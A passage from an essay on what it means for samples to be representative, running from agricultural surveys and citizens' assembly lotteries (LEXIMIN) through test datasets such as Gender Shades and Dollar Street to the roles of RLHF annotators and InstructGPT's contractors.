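Officials blamed the inaccurate estimates of the 1920s partly on neighbours who had misled the reporters. When the department began asking farmers only about their own farms, each farmer served as an example of the others instead of speaking for them, and a farmer known for good judgement may well have had a better harvest than the neighbours. The department eventually turned to probability sampling. Farmers could refuse to answer but could no longer volunteer, and officials had no lasting relationship with the people they picked at random. The purpose of the figures had also changed, as the New Deal government wanted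 them more for planning its own programmes than for helping farmers sell their crops. Chasalow and Levy quote one history's conclusion that "representativity had replaced participation".

Farmers gained little from taking part in a survey that gave the wrong answer, so this was not only a loss. The department still uses skilled volunteers for questions that call for judgement. In AgWeb's *How Is Crop Progress Data Collected?*, Steve Johnson of Iowa State University says he has reported for 15 years, driving a set route through his county every Sunday evening from April to November. A sample of farms is a good way to measure the harvest, but reporters like him estimate what share of the crop is in poor, fair or good condition, and to do that they have to decide what counts as good.

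### Who was missing from Middletown

Researchers who choose a sample for its likeness to a population have to decide which features count. Chasalow and Levy distinguish two reasons for including a feature, that it may affect the answer and that it may matter socially or politically. These reasons can lead to different panels. If ratings of a chatbot did not vary with ethnicity, a statistician could drop the ethnicity quota without making the estimate worse. Phillips would still have grounds to keep it, because a group with a history of exclusion has a claim to a place on the panel.

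The Lynds' *Middletown* shows how a researcher's picture of a population can decide who is included in a study. The Lynds left out Muncie's Black residents, whose numbers were growing, because they wanted to study cultural change without also having to deal with racial change. One table reports what local schoolchildren thought of a statement of white supremacy, "excluding the answers of Negroes". Leaving Black residents out might have been sensible in a book about one kind of town, but the name "Middletown" suggested that the town was average.

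The historian Sarah Igo concluded that the Lynds' representative community was "less an empirical than a normative proposition", an image of a simpler, white and Protestant America. In Fossen's terms, the Lynds' book portrayed the country as something it was not.

Quotas can hide this kind of exclusion, because a panel can meet its quotas for age, sex and region without including anyone who is blind or speaks another language at home.

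### Selection by lot

Choosing representatives by lot, or sortition, seems to avoid the need to pick which features of the population the group should match. If everyone has the same chance of being chosen and agrees to serve, a large enough group will probably resemble the population in every respect. Organisers use lotteries to form mini-publics, small groups of citizens that hear evidence and discuss a public question. The best known are citizens' assemblies. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) reports that more than 40 organisations in over 25 countries run these assemblies, and that two commissioned by the Irish parliament led to the legalisation of same-sex marriage and abortion.

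Political theorists value choosing an assembly by lottery for its fairness as well as for the likeness it produces. Fredrik Engelstad called equality of chances the "strongest normative argument in favour of sortition". If a seat on an assembly is a form of power and all citizens have an equal claim to it, an equal chance is a fair way to share it out, even if the draw produces a group unlike the population.

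Organisers of citizens' assemblies send thousands of invitations to random households or individuals, and typically 2 to 5% accept. *Reflections on the representativeness of citizens' assemblies and similar innovations*, by Spada and Tiago Peixoto, cites a high figure of 23% for a British assembly on Brexit in 2017, where 1,155 of the 5,000 people contacted agreed to take part. Those who accept are more likely to be graduates, among other differences, so the organisers use quotas to make a second selection from the volunteers.

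The quotas prevent organisers from giving every volunteer the same chance of selection. Suppose organisers invite 10,000 people, half of them graduates, and 6% of the graduates and 2% of the others volunteer. The pool contains 300 graduates and 100 non-graduates. If each volunteer had the same chance of joining a panel of 40, the panel would have about 30 graduates and 10 non-graduates. To get 20 of each, the organisers must give each graduate in the pool a 20 in 300 chance, or 6.7%, and each non-graduate a 20 in 100 chance, or 20%.

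One could reply that this is fair because, counted from the invitation, members of each group have a 20 in 5,000 chance of being selected, or 0.4%. In an earlier paper, four of the same authors tried to equalise chances over the whole process. Their method requires an estimate of how likely each individual was to volunteer, and Flanigan and colleagues worry that such estimates would be imprecise and hard for the public to check. They instead took the pool and the quotas as given and tried to make the volunteers' chances as equal as the quotas allow.

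### How the algorithm works

When quotas cover only one feature, organisers can draw at random within each group. But the ten assemblies that Flanigan and colleagues studied had quotas on four to eight features, such as age, region and education. Each person then belongs to several groups at once, and there are usually more combinations of features than seats.

Organisers used to pick members one at a time, at random from the volunteers who seemed unlikely to make a quota hard to meet later. This usually produced a panel that met the quotas, but nobody controlled each person's chance of selection. Flanigan and colleagues ran one widely used version, which they call LEGACY, 10,000 times on the volunteer pool of each of the ten assemblies. In nine of them, at least one volunteer had almost no chance of selection. The largest pool had 1,727 volunteers for 110 places, an average chance of 6.4%,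 but the unluckiest person's chance was at most 0.03%.

The people least likely to be selected had many features that were common in the pool. If graduates, older people and city dwellers all volunteer too often, an older graduate from a city is the easiest person to leave out. Such people are more likely to volunteer, but that can't make up for their low chance of selection, which was typically less than a hundredth of the average. Since 2 to 5% of people accept an invitation, nobody can be 100 times as likely as average to accept.

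The replacement, called LEXIMIN, draws a whole panel at once. A panel is valid if it has the right number of members, k, and if the number of members with each feature f lies between a lower quota ℓ and an upper quota u:

ℓ(f) ≤ number of members with feature f ≤ u(f).

A lottery gives each valid panel P a probability λ(P), and these probabilities add up to 1. A volunteer's chance of serving is the sum of λ(P) over all the panels that include them. LEXIMIN sets the probabilities to make the lowest individual chance as high as possible. Among the lotteries that achieve this, it maximizes the second-lowest chance, then the third-lowest, and so on.

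Flanigan and colleagues illustrate this with five volunteers for a panel of three. The panel must have two young members and one old one, including at least one woman and one man. Five panels are valid: Alice, Bob and Ciara; Alice, Bob and Dan; Bob, Ciara and Dan; Alice, Dan and Ella; and Ciara, Dan and Ella.

| Volunteer | Features | Chance under LEGACY | Chance under LEXIMIN |
|---|---|---|---|
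| Alice | Young woman | 58% | 67% |
| Bob | Old man | 67% | 50% |
| Ciara | Young woman | 58% | 67% |
| Dan | Young man | 83% | 67% |
| Ella | Old woman | 33% | 50% |

(The published supplement gives Dan 50% under LEGACY, but the chances of the four panels that include him add up to 83%.)

With three seats for five people, equal chances would be 60% each. The quotas make that impossible, because Bob and Ella are competing for one seat and their chances must add up to 100%. The lower of their two chances can therefore be at most 50%. The three young volunteers share two seats, which gives them 67% each. LEXIMIN reaches these figures by giving the first panel a probability of 1/3, the next two 1/12 each and the last two 1/4 each. Bob is on the first three panels, so his chance is 1/3 + 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/2.

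A real pool has far too many valid panels to list. The program starts with a few, works out the fairest lottery among them, and searches for the valid panel that would improve the lottery most. It adds that panel and repeats until no other panel would help. A theorem in geometry guarantees that a fairest lottery needs at most one more panel than there are volunteers. On a laptop, the program took 67 minutes for the pool of 1,727 volunteers and seconds for most of the others.

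For that pool, LEXIMIN raised the lowest chance of selection from at most 0.03% to 2.6%. Across all ten pools, the volunteer least likely to be selected had between 26% and 65% of the chance they would have had if everyone's chances were equal. The improvement is large, but considerable inequality remains. In one assembly, the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, fell from 59% to 43%, still slightly above the figure for incomes in the United States.

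The organisers of an assembly in Michigan made the draw public. They drew up 1,000 numbered panels of volunteers and picked one with three balls from lottery machines. Volunteers could look up how many panels they were on, so a person on 47 of them knew their chance of selection was 4.7%. Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia (2021), in *Fair Sortition Made Transparent*, tested such lotteries on data from real assemblies and found that they could be fair and easy to follow.

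No algorithm of this kind can make an unrepresentative pool representative. Equality by Lot's *Putting the practice of sortition on firmer foundations* (2021), a post on a blog about sortition, objects that quotas only "supposedly" compensate for how unrepresentative the volunteers are. The non-graduates who give up several weekends to discuss climate policy may differ from other non-graduates in the ways that matter, as the volunteers from group B did in the weighting example. Quotas on single features also don't control combinations of features. In the assembly with the largest pool, both methods left some groups defined by two features more than 15 percentage points away from their share of the population. Volunteers can also improve their chances of selection by lying, for example by claiming a political view that few others in the pool hold.

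### Lafont's objection

Some supporters of mini-publics want to let them make binding decisions, without a referendum or a vote in parliament. The philosopher Cristina Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, argues that this would make a political system less democratic, even if the assembly mirrored the population perfectly. She concentrates on Deliberative Polls, in which a random sample of citizens receives balanced information, discusses an issue in groups and then gives its opinions. The political scientist James Fishkin, who developed them, says they represent what the public would think under good conditions.

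Lafont considers two reasons why other citizens should accept the result. The first is that discussion leads to better decisions. But if better decisions are the aim, the members don't need to resemble the public. Organisers could add experts or foreigners, or remove people likely to be biased, as courts do with juries. The same argument would also count against letting everyone else vote in elections, since most voters haven't taken part in such discussions.

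The second reason is that the members mirror us, so we would have reached the same conclusion. Lafont replies that this can't be true of everyone. Suppose the 100 members of an assembly read the same papers and hear the same arguments, then vote 60 to 40 for a new policy. A citizen at home can't know which side she would have joined, and if she opposes the policy, the majority is neither like her nor accountable to her. Lafont compares asking her to trust that majority with asking someone who trusts Oxfam on poverty to trust the Chamber of Commerce as well.

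Discussion can also make the members less representative of the public. Their opinions match the public's beforehand but often differ afterwards. The event is held to produce this change, but by then the members have become more like experts. Lafont therefore calls it usurpation to present their conclusions as the voice of the people.

Fishkin replies that a government has to listen to something, and that the alternative is usually an ordinary poll of people who have hardly thought about the question. In a 2011 Deliberative Poll on pensions in Japan, 69% of participants supported moving to private accounts before the discussion and only 29% did afterwards, apparently because they had realised that they would bear the investment risk themselves. Fishkin asks which result a democratic government should follow, and compares the choice to taking a jury's verdict before or after the trial. He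 denies that other citizens would be following blindly, since they can read the participants' reasons. He has also proposed a national holiday on which everyone could deliberate, which would remove the objection if most people took part.

The reply is persuasive as a defence of using assemblies for advice, but weaker as a defence of giving them binding power. If the Japanese government was going to consult the public anyway, it learned more from the second result. Voters on the losing side of an election also have to live with a decision they oppose, but they had a vote and can try again next time. Citizens outside an assembly have no vote in its decision and no later chance to reverse it. A parliament could authorise an assembly by passing a law to create it, much as it authorises a court, but the authority would then come from the parliament and not from the members' likeness to the public.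 In Ireland, voters made the final decision on both marriage and abortion in referendums.

Lafont herself accepts several advisory uses. For example, a minority that has lost the public argument could point to an assembly whose members came to share its view after hearing the evidence. That would give the majority a reason to reconsider, though it wouldn't settle the matter.

A panel can have the right to decide without being good evidence of public opinion, and vice versa. A fair lottery gives every citizen a claim to have been treated equally, and a law can give the winners the right to decide, but neither shows what the population thinks. Even if all 100 members of the imaginary assembly had been a simple random sample, with nobody declining, the 60% vote would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The real uncertainty would be larger, because people who have spent a weekend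 talking to each other no longer form their opinions independently. A polling company with no authority from anyone may still estimate public opinion very accurately. A company that treated its annotators as a small legislature, or asked a sample of the public to write rules for its model, would need to say whether it was claiming that the group had the right to decide or that it was good evidence of public opinion.

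Spada and Peixoto think that the statistical defence of most assemblies fails, since few have more than about 70 members, but they would keep the lottery because it makes it harder for organised groups to dominate. When the Obama White House invited questions for an online meeting, over 92,000 people posted questions and visitors cast about 3.6 million votes on them. Seven of the ten most popular questions about the budget concerned legalising marijuana, after a campaign by a group that supported it, though few Americans can have considered it the main budget issue during an economic crisis. A lottery would have made such a campaign much harder, because an organised group can't control whether its members are drawn.

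## Test datasets in machine learning: matching the population or covering every group

Many benchmarks consist only of photographs, posts or exam questions with correct answers attached, with no panel of people. Machine-learning researchers mean at least three things when they call such items representative. They may mean that the items come from the same source as the training data, that they resemble the cases the system will handle in use, or that they include enough cases from every group to show how well the system works for each.

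### The same source or the same use

Testing a model on a held-back part of its dataset shows whether it has merely memorised its training examples, but not whether the whole dataset is peculiar in some way, because the held-back part shares the peculiarity.

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite a 2020 review of studies in which researchers trained medical systems on American patients' records. Of these studies, 71% used patients from California, Massachusetts or New York, and 34 states contributed no patients. If a Boston hospital splits its records at random to train and test a system, the score on the held-out patients is a fair guide to how the system will do on similar patients at that hospital, but it may be a poor guide to how the system will do at a rural clinic in another state.

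The standard theory assumes that future cases will come from the same distribution as the training data. Chasalow and Levy quote the statistician David Hand, who thought this assumption was "perhaps more often incorrect than correct". The world also changes after the data are collected. In an example from Bergman and colleagues, a set of Indonesian street signs from 1985 may not match the signs there today.

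Even if a test set matches the population well, it may not show whether a prediction is acceptable. In the 1880s, American life insurers charged Black customers the standard premium for two-thirds of the standard benefit, and justified this with death rates from the 1870 census. Held-out records from 1870 would have confirmed the insurers' figures. Activists replied that data from so soon after slavery could not represent the future, and that equal treatment was a right regardless of the data. Chasalow and Levy report that several northern states passed laws against the practice.

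### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known study of an unbalanced test set, examined three commercial programs that guessed from a photograph whether someone was a man or a woman. Lighter-skinned people made up 86.2% of Adience and 79.6% of IJB-A, two existing benchmarks for such software. The US government had released IJB-A as a geographically diverse collection.

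Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. They used politicians because governments publish their photographs under permissive licences. They picked Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden because these countries had many women in parliament and, between them, people at both ends of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of six skin types, which the researchers grouped into "lighter" and "darker". They used skin type instead of race because racial categories differ between countries and each includes people with many skin colours.

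The table gives the share of each group that the programs misclassified in the spring of 2017.

| Group | Share of benchmark | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 21.3% | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 25.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 100% | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

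A program's overall score depends heavily on who is in the test. Only 4.4% of the people in IJB-A were darker-skinned women. If Microsoft's program had made errors at the same rates on IJB-A's mix of people, its overall error rate would have been

0.044 × 20.8% + 0.160 × 6.0% + 0.202 × 1.7% + 0.594 × 0% ≈ 2.2%,

about a third of the 6.3% in the table. Neither figure is the error rate for humanity, or for Microsoft's customers, because neither test set is a miniature of those populations. The four error rates are more useful than any average of them, since a customer can reweight them to fit its own users.

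The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, which might have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this by looking only at South Africa, whose parliament had good photographs and members of many skin types. There, Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else. Only about 27 of the 437 South Africans were lighter-skinned women, which makes the comparison a little uncertain, but the other two programs also did worst on darker-skinned women.

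The cause is less certain. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that skin colour might correlate with face shapes or styles of gender presentation that were rare in the training data. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) tested this idea on an approximate copy of their benchmark. According to a summary in *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021), the 2018 paper again found the lowest accuracy for darker-skinned women but concluded that skin type alone had little effect. If that is right, a test set balanced on skin type can detect the failure, but merely adding darker skin tones to the training data may not fix it.

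All three companies released new versions within seven months. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test and found that the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, depending on the company. Two companies not in the original study did much worse. Amazon's program misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's 22.5%, although their overall error rates were only 8.7% and 6.6%.

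The improvement may not have spread to other tasks. In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) tested programs on photographs of 80 celebrities, 20 from each of the four groups. On guessing gender, the gap between the best and worst group was 0.25 points for Microsoft and 0.5 for Amazon, but 19.1 for Clarifai. On guessing age, Microsoft and Amazon both had gaps of about 29 points. Raji and colleagues suspect that companies fix only what auditors test. But age is also much harder to guess, and a program that gets gender right more than 99% of the time has little room for a gap. Clarifai's gap on gender is better evidence for their suspicion, because no one had publicly audited its program.

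Recognising a particular person is a different task, and it is the one police use. According to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), the US standards agency NIST found that false match rates differed between demographic groups by orders of magnitude.

### Soap in Nepal

Test sets of object photographs can also leave people out. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) tested six recognition systems, five of them commercial, on Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household items from 264 homes in 54 countries that includes each family's monthly income. The study counted an answer as correct if any of a system's top five predictions named the object. All six systems misidentified soap photographed in a Nepali home as food.

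On average, the six systems were about 10 percentage points less accurate for homes with monthly incomes below $50 than for homes with monthly incomes above $3,500, and all six showed the same pattern. Accuracy was about 15 points higher in the United States than in Somalia or Burkina Faso, but the figures for single countries are rough because the collection averages five homes per country.

DeVries and colleagues traced the problem partly to where the images in commonly used datasets come from. ImageNet and two other datasets contain few pictures from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia relative to their populations. The datasets' makers also used English search terms to find images on the web. A search for "wedding" in Hindi returns different pictures from a search in English, and some objects have no English name.

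Some of the errors depend on what counts as a correct answer. In a few of Dollar Street's categories, the labels describe what an object is for, so a "refrigerator" may be a pot that keeps food cool. A system that correctly called it a pot would be marked wrong. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) gives each picture two labels to address this, so a straw mat is both a "straw mat" and an "object used for sleeping". More varied pictures are therefore not enough if the categories still come from one place.

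### Sampling hate speech in Portuguese

The Pilot Parliaments Benchmark has groups of roughly equal size, and Raji and Buolamwini call such a test set "user-representative". Bergman and colleagues object that the user is often the wrong person to consider. The user of a face-recognition system may be a police officer, while the people most affected are those whose faces the officer searches. Bergman and colleagues call these people the data subjects and argue that a test should cover them. They also doubt that a test should aim for groups of equal size.

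Their main example is a program that detects hate speech in Portuguese and has to work wherever people speak the language. A random sample of Portuguese posts would come overwhelmingly from Brazil, which has by far the most speakers, and most of the posts would be harmless. The sample might contain too few posts from Angola or Mozambique to measure how well the program works there. Taking the same number of posts from each country would help, but the Mozambican posts might still repeat a handful of phrases and miss most of the insults people use there.

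Bergman and colleagues propose "subject-domain" sampling instead. The developer first decides which groups the system must work for, then works with experts and members of those groups to learn how the thing the system is meant to detect varies within each group. The word *bicha*, for instance, means a queue in Portugal and is a slur in Brazil. If Portugal had ten times as many distinct hateful expressions as Brazil, the test set might need ten times as many hateful examples from Portugal, despite Portugal's much smaller population. Weighting can't make up for missing examples, because counting one Mozambican post 50 times adds no new expressions.

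A test set built this way is good at finding failures. But its overall score means little without reweighting, as with the panel that included extra blind evaluators, so the developer should report the results for each country separately. The method also relies on the experts knowing which expressions exist, so the test will miss any kind of abuse they have never come across.

Few researchers seem to choose their data with groups of people in mind. Bergman and colleagues read 32 papers from the datasets track of NeurIPS 2022, a random fifth of those accepted plus a prizewinner. About a third built on or combined existing datasets, and about a third collected data from the web. Four papers made claims about representation and eight about diversity, but only three research teams explicitly considered groups of people when assembling their data.

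### Measuring a match and measuring coverage

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard recommend replacing the word "representative" with one of three measurable concepts. A reflection is a miniature of the population, coverage has its usual meaning, and representatives are single cases that stand for whole groups. Researchers can measure the last by the average distance between the typical case and the other members of its group.

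One measure of reflection is the earth mover's distance. It treats the population and the sample as two piles of soil and measures the work needed to turn one into the other, counting both how much soil moves and how far. The distance is zero when the sample has the same proportions as the population. For ordered categories one step apart, it is the sum of the gaps between the cumulative shares. Suppose 50% of households are poor, 30% are in the middle and 20% are rich, but the shares in the sample are 20%, 30% and 50%. The cumulative shares are 50% and 80% in the population and 20% and 50% in the sample, so the distance is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6.

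For coverage, they suggest Shannon entropy, which is highest when all groups are the same size:

C = −Σ sᵢ log sᵢ,

where sᵢ is the share of the sample in group i. With four equal groups, C is about 1.39. Applied to the four groups in *Gender Shades*, the formula gives 1.38 for the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, 1.09 for Adience and 1.06 for IJB-A.

Entropy doesn't measure variety within a group, so a benchmark with 300 copies of the same woman's portrait would score as well as one with portraits of 300 women. Geometric diversity is meant to measure this variety. It represents each item as a vector (a list of numbers) and calculates the volume the vectors span, √det(DᵀD), where the columns of D are the vectors. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) span an area of 1. The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) point in nearly the same direction and span an area of only 0.1, and two identical vectors span an area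 of 0. The result depends on which numbers describe the items. If they capture the background of a photograph better than the face, a selection that scores as diverse may have varied backgrounds but still show mostly men.

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard also compared reflection and coverage in an experiment, though on training data rather than test data. They trained two models to predict Californians' incomes from census records. One used a sample that matched the state's population on age, sex and race. The other used a coverage sample of the same size, which favoured people whose records resembled few others. When tested on other Californians, the coverage model's average squared error was about 5% higher. But it treated white and Native American people with similar incomes more alike, and when the researchers applied both models to the 49 other states and Puerto Rico, it did better in 41 of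 the 50. A matched sample seems the better choice if a system will be used only where its data came from, and a coverage sample if it will be used elsewhere.

### Which tasks does a benchmark sample?

The population that a language-model benchmark is meant to represent is harder to identify than a population of Portuguese posts or household objects, which exist whether or not anyone tests a model on them. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists mathematical reasoning, legal reasoning and deception among the capabilities that researchers test. Nobody has a list of all the problems that require legal reasoning, so researchers cannot draw a random sample of them.

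Suppose a model answers 800 out of 1,000 legal questions correctly, which gives a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. Carro and colleagues recommend reporting such margins so that readers can tell real progress from chance. But the margin only accounts for random variation in which questions were drawn from a larger pool of similar ones. If three American lawyers wrote all the questions from bar-exam textbooks, the margin does not account for how different the model's accuracy might be on questions that a tenant in Nairobi might ask.

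A developer could define the population as the requests people make and sample from logs of real conversations. Testing on that sample would estimate how well a model handles an average request, but the sample would probably contain few of the rare requests where a mistake does serious harm, such as questions about drug doses. Logs also record only what people already ask chatbots to do. If users have learned that a model is bad at a task, they stop asking for it, and the sample misses that weakness.

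Another approach is to divide a field into skills and write test items for each. CheckList, a tool for testing language software, does this for features of language, and its developers used it to find bugs that earlier tests had missed. Bergman and colleagues praise the method but point out that it covers only English, a limitation its developers don't state in their paper.

They doubt that anyone could build a representative test for a general-purpose model, because its developer hasn't decided who will use it or for what. They add that one might even argue that nobody can show that a general-purpose system exists, since no test could cover everything. That goes too far, because by the same standard nobody could show that a doctor was a good general practitioner. Success on many different tests is evidence of general ability, even if the tests are not a random sample. It is much weaker evidence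 that the model will work for a particular group or task that the tests left out.

Benchmarks can also become less representative with use. Chasalow and Levy compare popular datasets to the fruit fly in biology, which so many laboratories study that its peculiarities shape the whole field. Once developers use a benchmark to choose between versions of a model, a model may score higher only because it has become better at those particular items. This can happen even if the items were originally a random sample.

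### "Please Don't Include Us"

Some critics would rather keep certain groups out of datasets than cover them better. Chasalow and Levy mention a 2019 workshop called "Please Don't Include Us".

One problem is how companies get the data. IBM built Diversity in Faces, a dataset intended to be more varied than earlier ones, from photographs on Flickr. The licences allowed reuse, but Raji and colleagues note that neither the photographers nor the people pictured had agreed to the photographs being used in a face-recognition dataset. When companies try to fill gaps in their data, the burden of being included without consent falls mostly on the groups that were missing, who often have the most to fear from being identified.

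A system that is accurate for every group may still do harm, depending on what it is used for. Buolamwini and Gebru cite an investigation that found American police were more likely to run face-recognition searches on Black people than on others. Better accuracy on darker skin should mean fewer false matches, but it also makes the surveillance more effective. Raji and colleagues argue that guessing gender can do harm even when the guess is right, for example by reinforcing stereotypes, so closing the accuracy gap may have been the wrong goal.

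The objection about consent is easier to answer for test data than for training data, because a test needs far fewer people. The Pilot Parliaments Benchmark used official portraits of public figures, and Casual Conversations, another dataset that Bergman and colleagues discuss, used videos of paid participants. Leaving a group out of the test also hides the system's errors on that group, as the older benchmarks did for darker-skinned women, without preventing anyone from using the system on them.

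None of this addresses objections to the system itself. For people who hold them, Bergman and colleagues suggest giving communities ownership of their data and a say in the design, and asking whether anyone should build the system at all. Relying on consent also brings back the problem of non-response. A developer who tests only on volunteers may never find out how well the system works on the people most worried about surveillance, who are probably the least likely to volunteer their faces.

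## Who annotators are meant to stand for: the designers, the facts or the public

Suppose an AI company shows 100 annotators a joke that its model wrote, and 60 of them find it offensive. If the company wanted to know whether the joke broke its content policy, the split suggests that its instructions were unclear. If it wanted to know how the public would react, the split may be the answer. And if it had promised to let the annotators decide, it should stop the model from telling the joke, even if its staff think the joke is harmless.

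*The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 95 papers and found it unclear how developers should collect feedback on people's values without bias. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) argues that developers rarely say what annotators are for, and that they need to decide this first.

### Extension, evidence and authority

Under what Coyne calls the extension model, annotators apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider, much as an examiner's assistants mark papers from the examiner's notes. The designers can overrule any annotator they disagree with.

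On the evidence model, annotators tell the designers something they didn't know. This may be a fact, such as whether a drug dose is correct, or a community's opinion, such as whether most people would find a joke offensive. Designers have the same reason to heed these answers as any other good evidence, and can set them aside if they have better evidence.

On the authority model, the annotators form a "mini-legislature" that represents the public, so their decision gives the designers a reason to follow it even if the designers think it is wrong.

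Each model has consequences for how a company should run its annotation, which Coyne works out for four stages.

| Model | Whom to hire | What to ask | How to check the answers | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers do | Which answer best fits company policy? | Compare them with the designers' own labels and with each other | Usually take the majority |
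| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | Given what you know, is this true? | See whether annotators agree | Usually take the majority |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Use neither agreement nor the designers' labels | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Should the system be able to produce this? | Use neither agreement nor the designers' labels | Depends on what is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

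Many developers report how often their annotators agree, as a sign of quality. This makes sense when there is a right answer. Suppose three annotators check a drug dose, and each is right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 ≈ 0.90.

This is a small case of Condorcet's jury theorem, under which majorities become more reliable as more people vote, as long as each voter is right more often than not. Agreement is a good sign only if the annotators reached their answers independently, because annotators who all learned the same wrong dose from one website would also agree.

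When the company wants to know what a community thinks, high agreement may mean that something has gone wrong. If 60% of the public find the joke offensive and the annotators are a perfect sample, two annotators picked at random will agree only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. If the company mistook this disagreement for poor work and dismissed everyone in the minority, agreement would rise to 100%, but the company would wrongly estimate that the whole public finds the joke offensive.

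Coyne says less about how to check annotators' work when agreement between them doesn't show its quality. A company still has to catch people who click at random. It could ask each person the same question again a week later and compare the answers, which tests for carelessness without penalising unusual opinions.

### Can annotators have authority?

One objection to the authority model is that nobody chose these representatives. Coyne accepts that a lone annotator has no authority and that the public hasn't voted for any annotators. The model relies instead on the argument for selection by lot, that a randomly chosen group can have some authority over the population it comes from. But that argument applies only if everyone in the population has a chance of being selected. People outside an opt-in panel have no chance, so the argument would cover few of the annotators that AI companies use.

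Coyne is mainly concerned with the annotators' authority over the designers, who can consent by setting up the process and agreeing to follow the result. The model's users have consented neither to this process nor to the designers deciding alone. Letting a random group decide may still be fairer than leaving the decision to the designers, but that doesn't oblige users to accept the group's decisions.

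The other main objection is that the company hires the annotators, writes their questions and can ignore their answers. Coyne replies that organisations can give away some of their power, as governments do when they create independent agencies. The comparison is imperfect because an agency's independence usually rests on a public law, while a company can change the wording of a question or the mix of annotators without anyone outside noticing. The company could make the delegation more credible by publishing the questions in advance and committing to act on the results.

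Coyne's own example of authority in practice is jury learning, a method that Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022. Software predicts how each annotator would label a comment, and the developer decides which groups should sit on a simulated jury and in what proportions. This gives minorities more influence than a simple majority vote would, but it leaves the developer with authority over who is represented.

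Companies may also claim a public mandate based on very little participation. In *Democratic Perspectives and Institutional Capture of Crowdsourced Evaluations*, sarin and Bao (2024) observe that programmes with "democratic" aims mostly ask people to rate the quality of a model's answers. Choosing the better of two replies gives a person no say in what the model is for. *Experimental Publics*, a paper on events where members of the public try to make AI systems misbehave, similarly distinguishes instrumental feedback from deliberative feedback. It connects this distinction to the dispute between Walter Lippmann, who doubted that ordinary people could judge the details of policy, and John Dewey, who thought democracy depended on public discussion.

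Coyne warns of "responsibility laundering", in which a company keeps control of decisions but says that the public or the experts made them. If the model later causes harm, the blame seems to fall partly on people who had little power to prevent it.

The evidence and authority roles can support each other. People may have reason to follow a jury's verdict, for example, both because juries tend to be right and because the members were chosen at random. Extension can't be combined with authority, since hiring people who agree with the designers removes the independence that authority depends on. Extension usually conflicts with evidence too, unless the designers want the model to follow the facts or the community's standards.

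Coyne therefore recommends separate annotation processes for separate questions. The company can settle the model's tone itself, because the model is its product. For drug doses, it should consult people with medical knowledge, and for offensive language, a sample of the community. For political controversies, Coyne favours authority, and gives the example of whether a model should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. Who won is a matter of fact, so a representative group could at most decide whether the model should discuss the subject.

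Separate processes cost more, and somebody still has to decide what to do when their results conflict, for instance when the most accurate answer is also offensive. Coyne suggests asking again whether the designers, the evidence or the public should settle these conflicts.

### The contractors behind InstructGPT

InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, was one of the first widely used models to rely on RLHF. Its developers at OpenAI were unusually open about whose judgements they had used. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that they hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelance marketplace Upwork.

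Candidates had to flag sensitive text, rank several answers to the same prompt and write replies to delicate requests. The researchers had done the same flagging and ranking, and they looked for people who agreed with them at least 75% of the time, though this was not a strict cutoff. They also wanted an average score of 6 out of 7 for the written replies. For legal reasons they couldn't hire by demographic group, so they asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge.

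The contractors then worked from detailed instructions and could ask the researchers about hard cases in a shared chat room. Coyne classes this as extension, which is close to the paper's own description: "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study".

Coyne also finds some inconsistency in the hiring, since the test on sensitive text and the question about cultural groups suggest that OpenAI wanted evidence from people who knew things the researchers didn't. That is a fair reading of the question about cultural groups. But the researchers marked the test on sensitive text against their own labels, which is consistent with extension.

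Coyne also thinks that annotators told to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" couldn't have known whether to apply the company's idea of harm, their own or the community's. The instructions defined all three words at some length and included a warning not to assume that "football" meant American football. But for borderline cases, they told contractors to ask which answer they would rather receive from an assistant trying to help them. This invites personal preference, so two careful contractors could have followed the instructions differently.

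Ouyang and colleagues sent the contractors a voluntary survey, and 19 replied. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three-quarters were under 35, none was 65 or older, and nearly nine in ten had a degree. They described the group as "clearly not representative" of everyone who would use the models or be affected by them.

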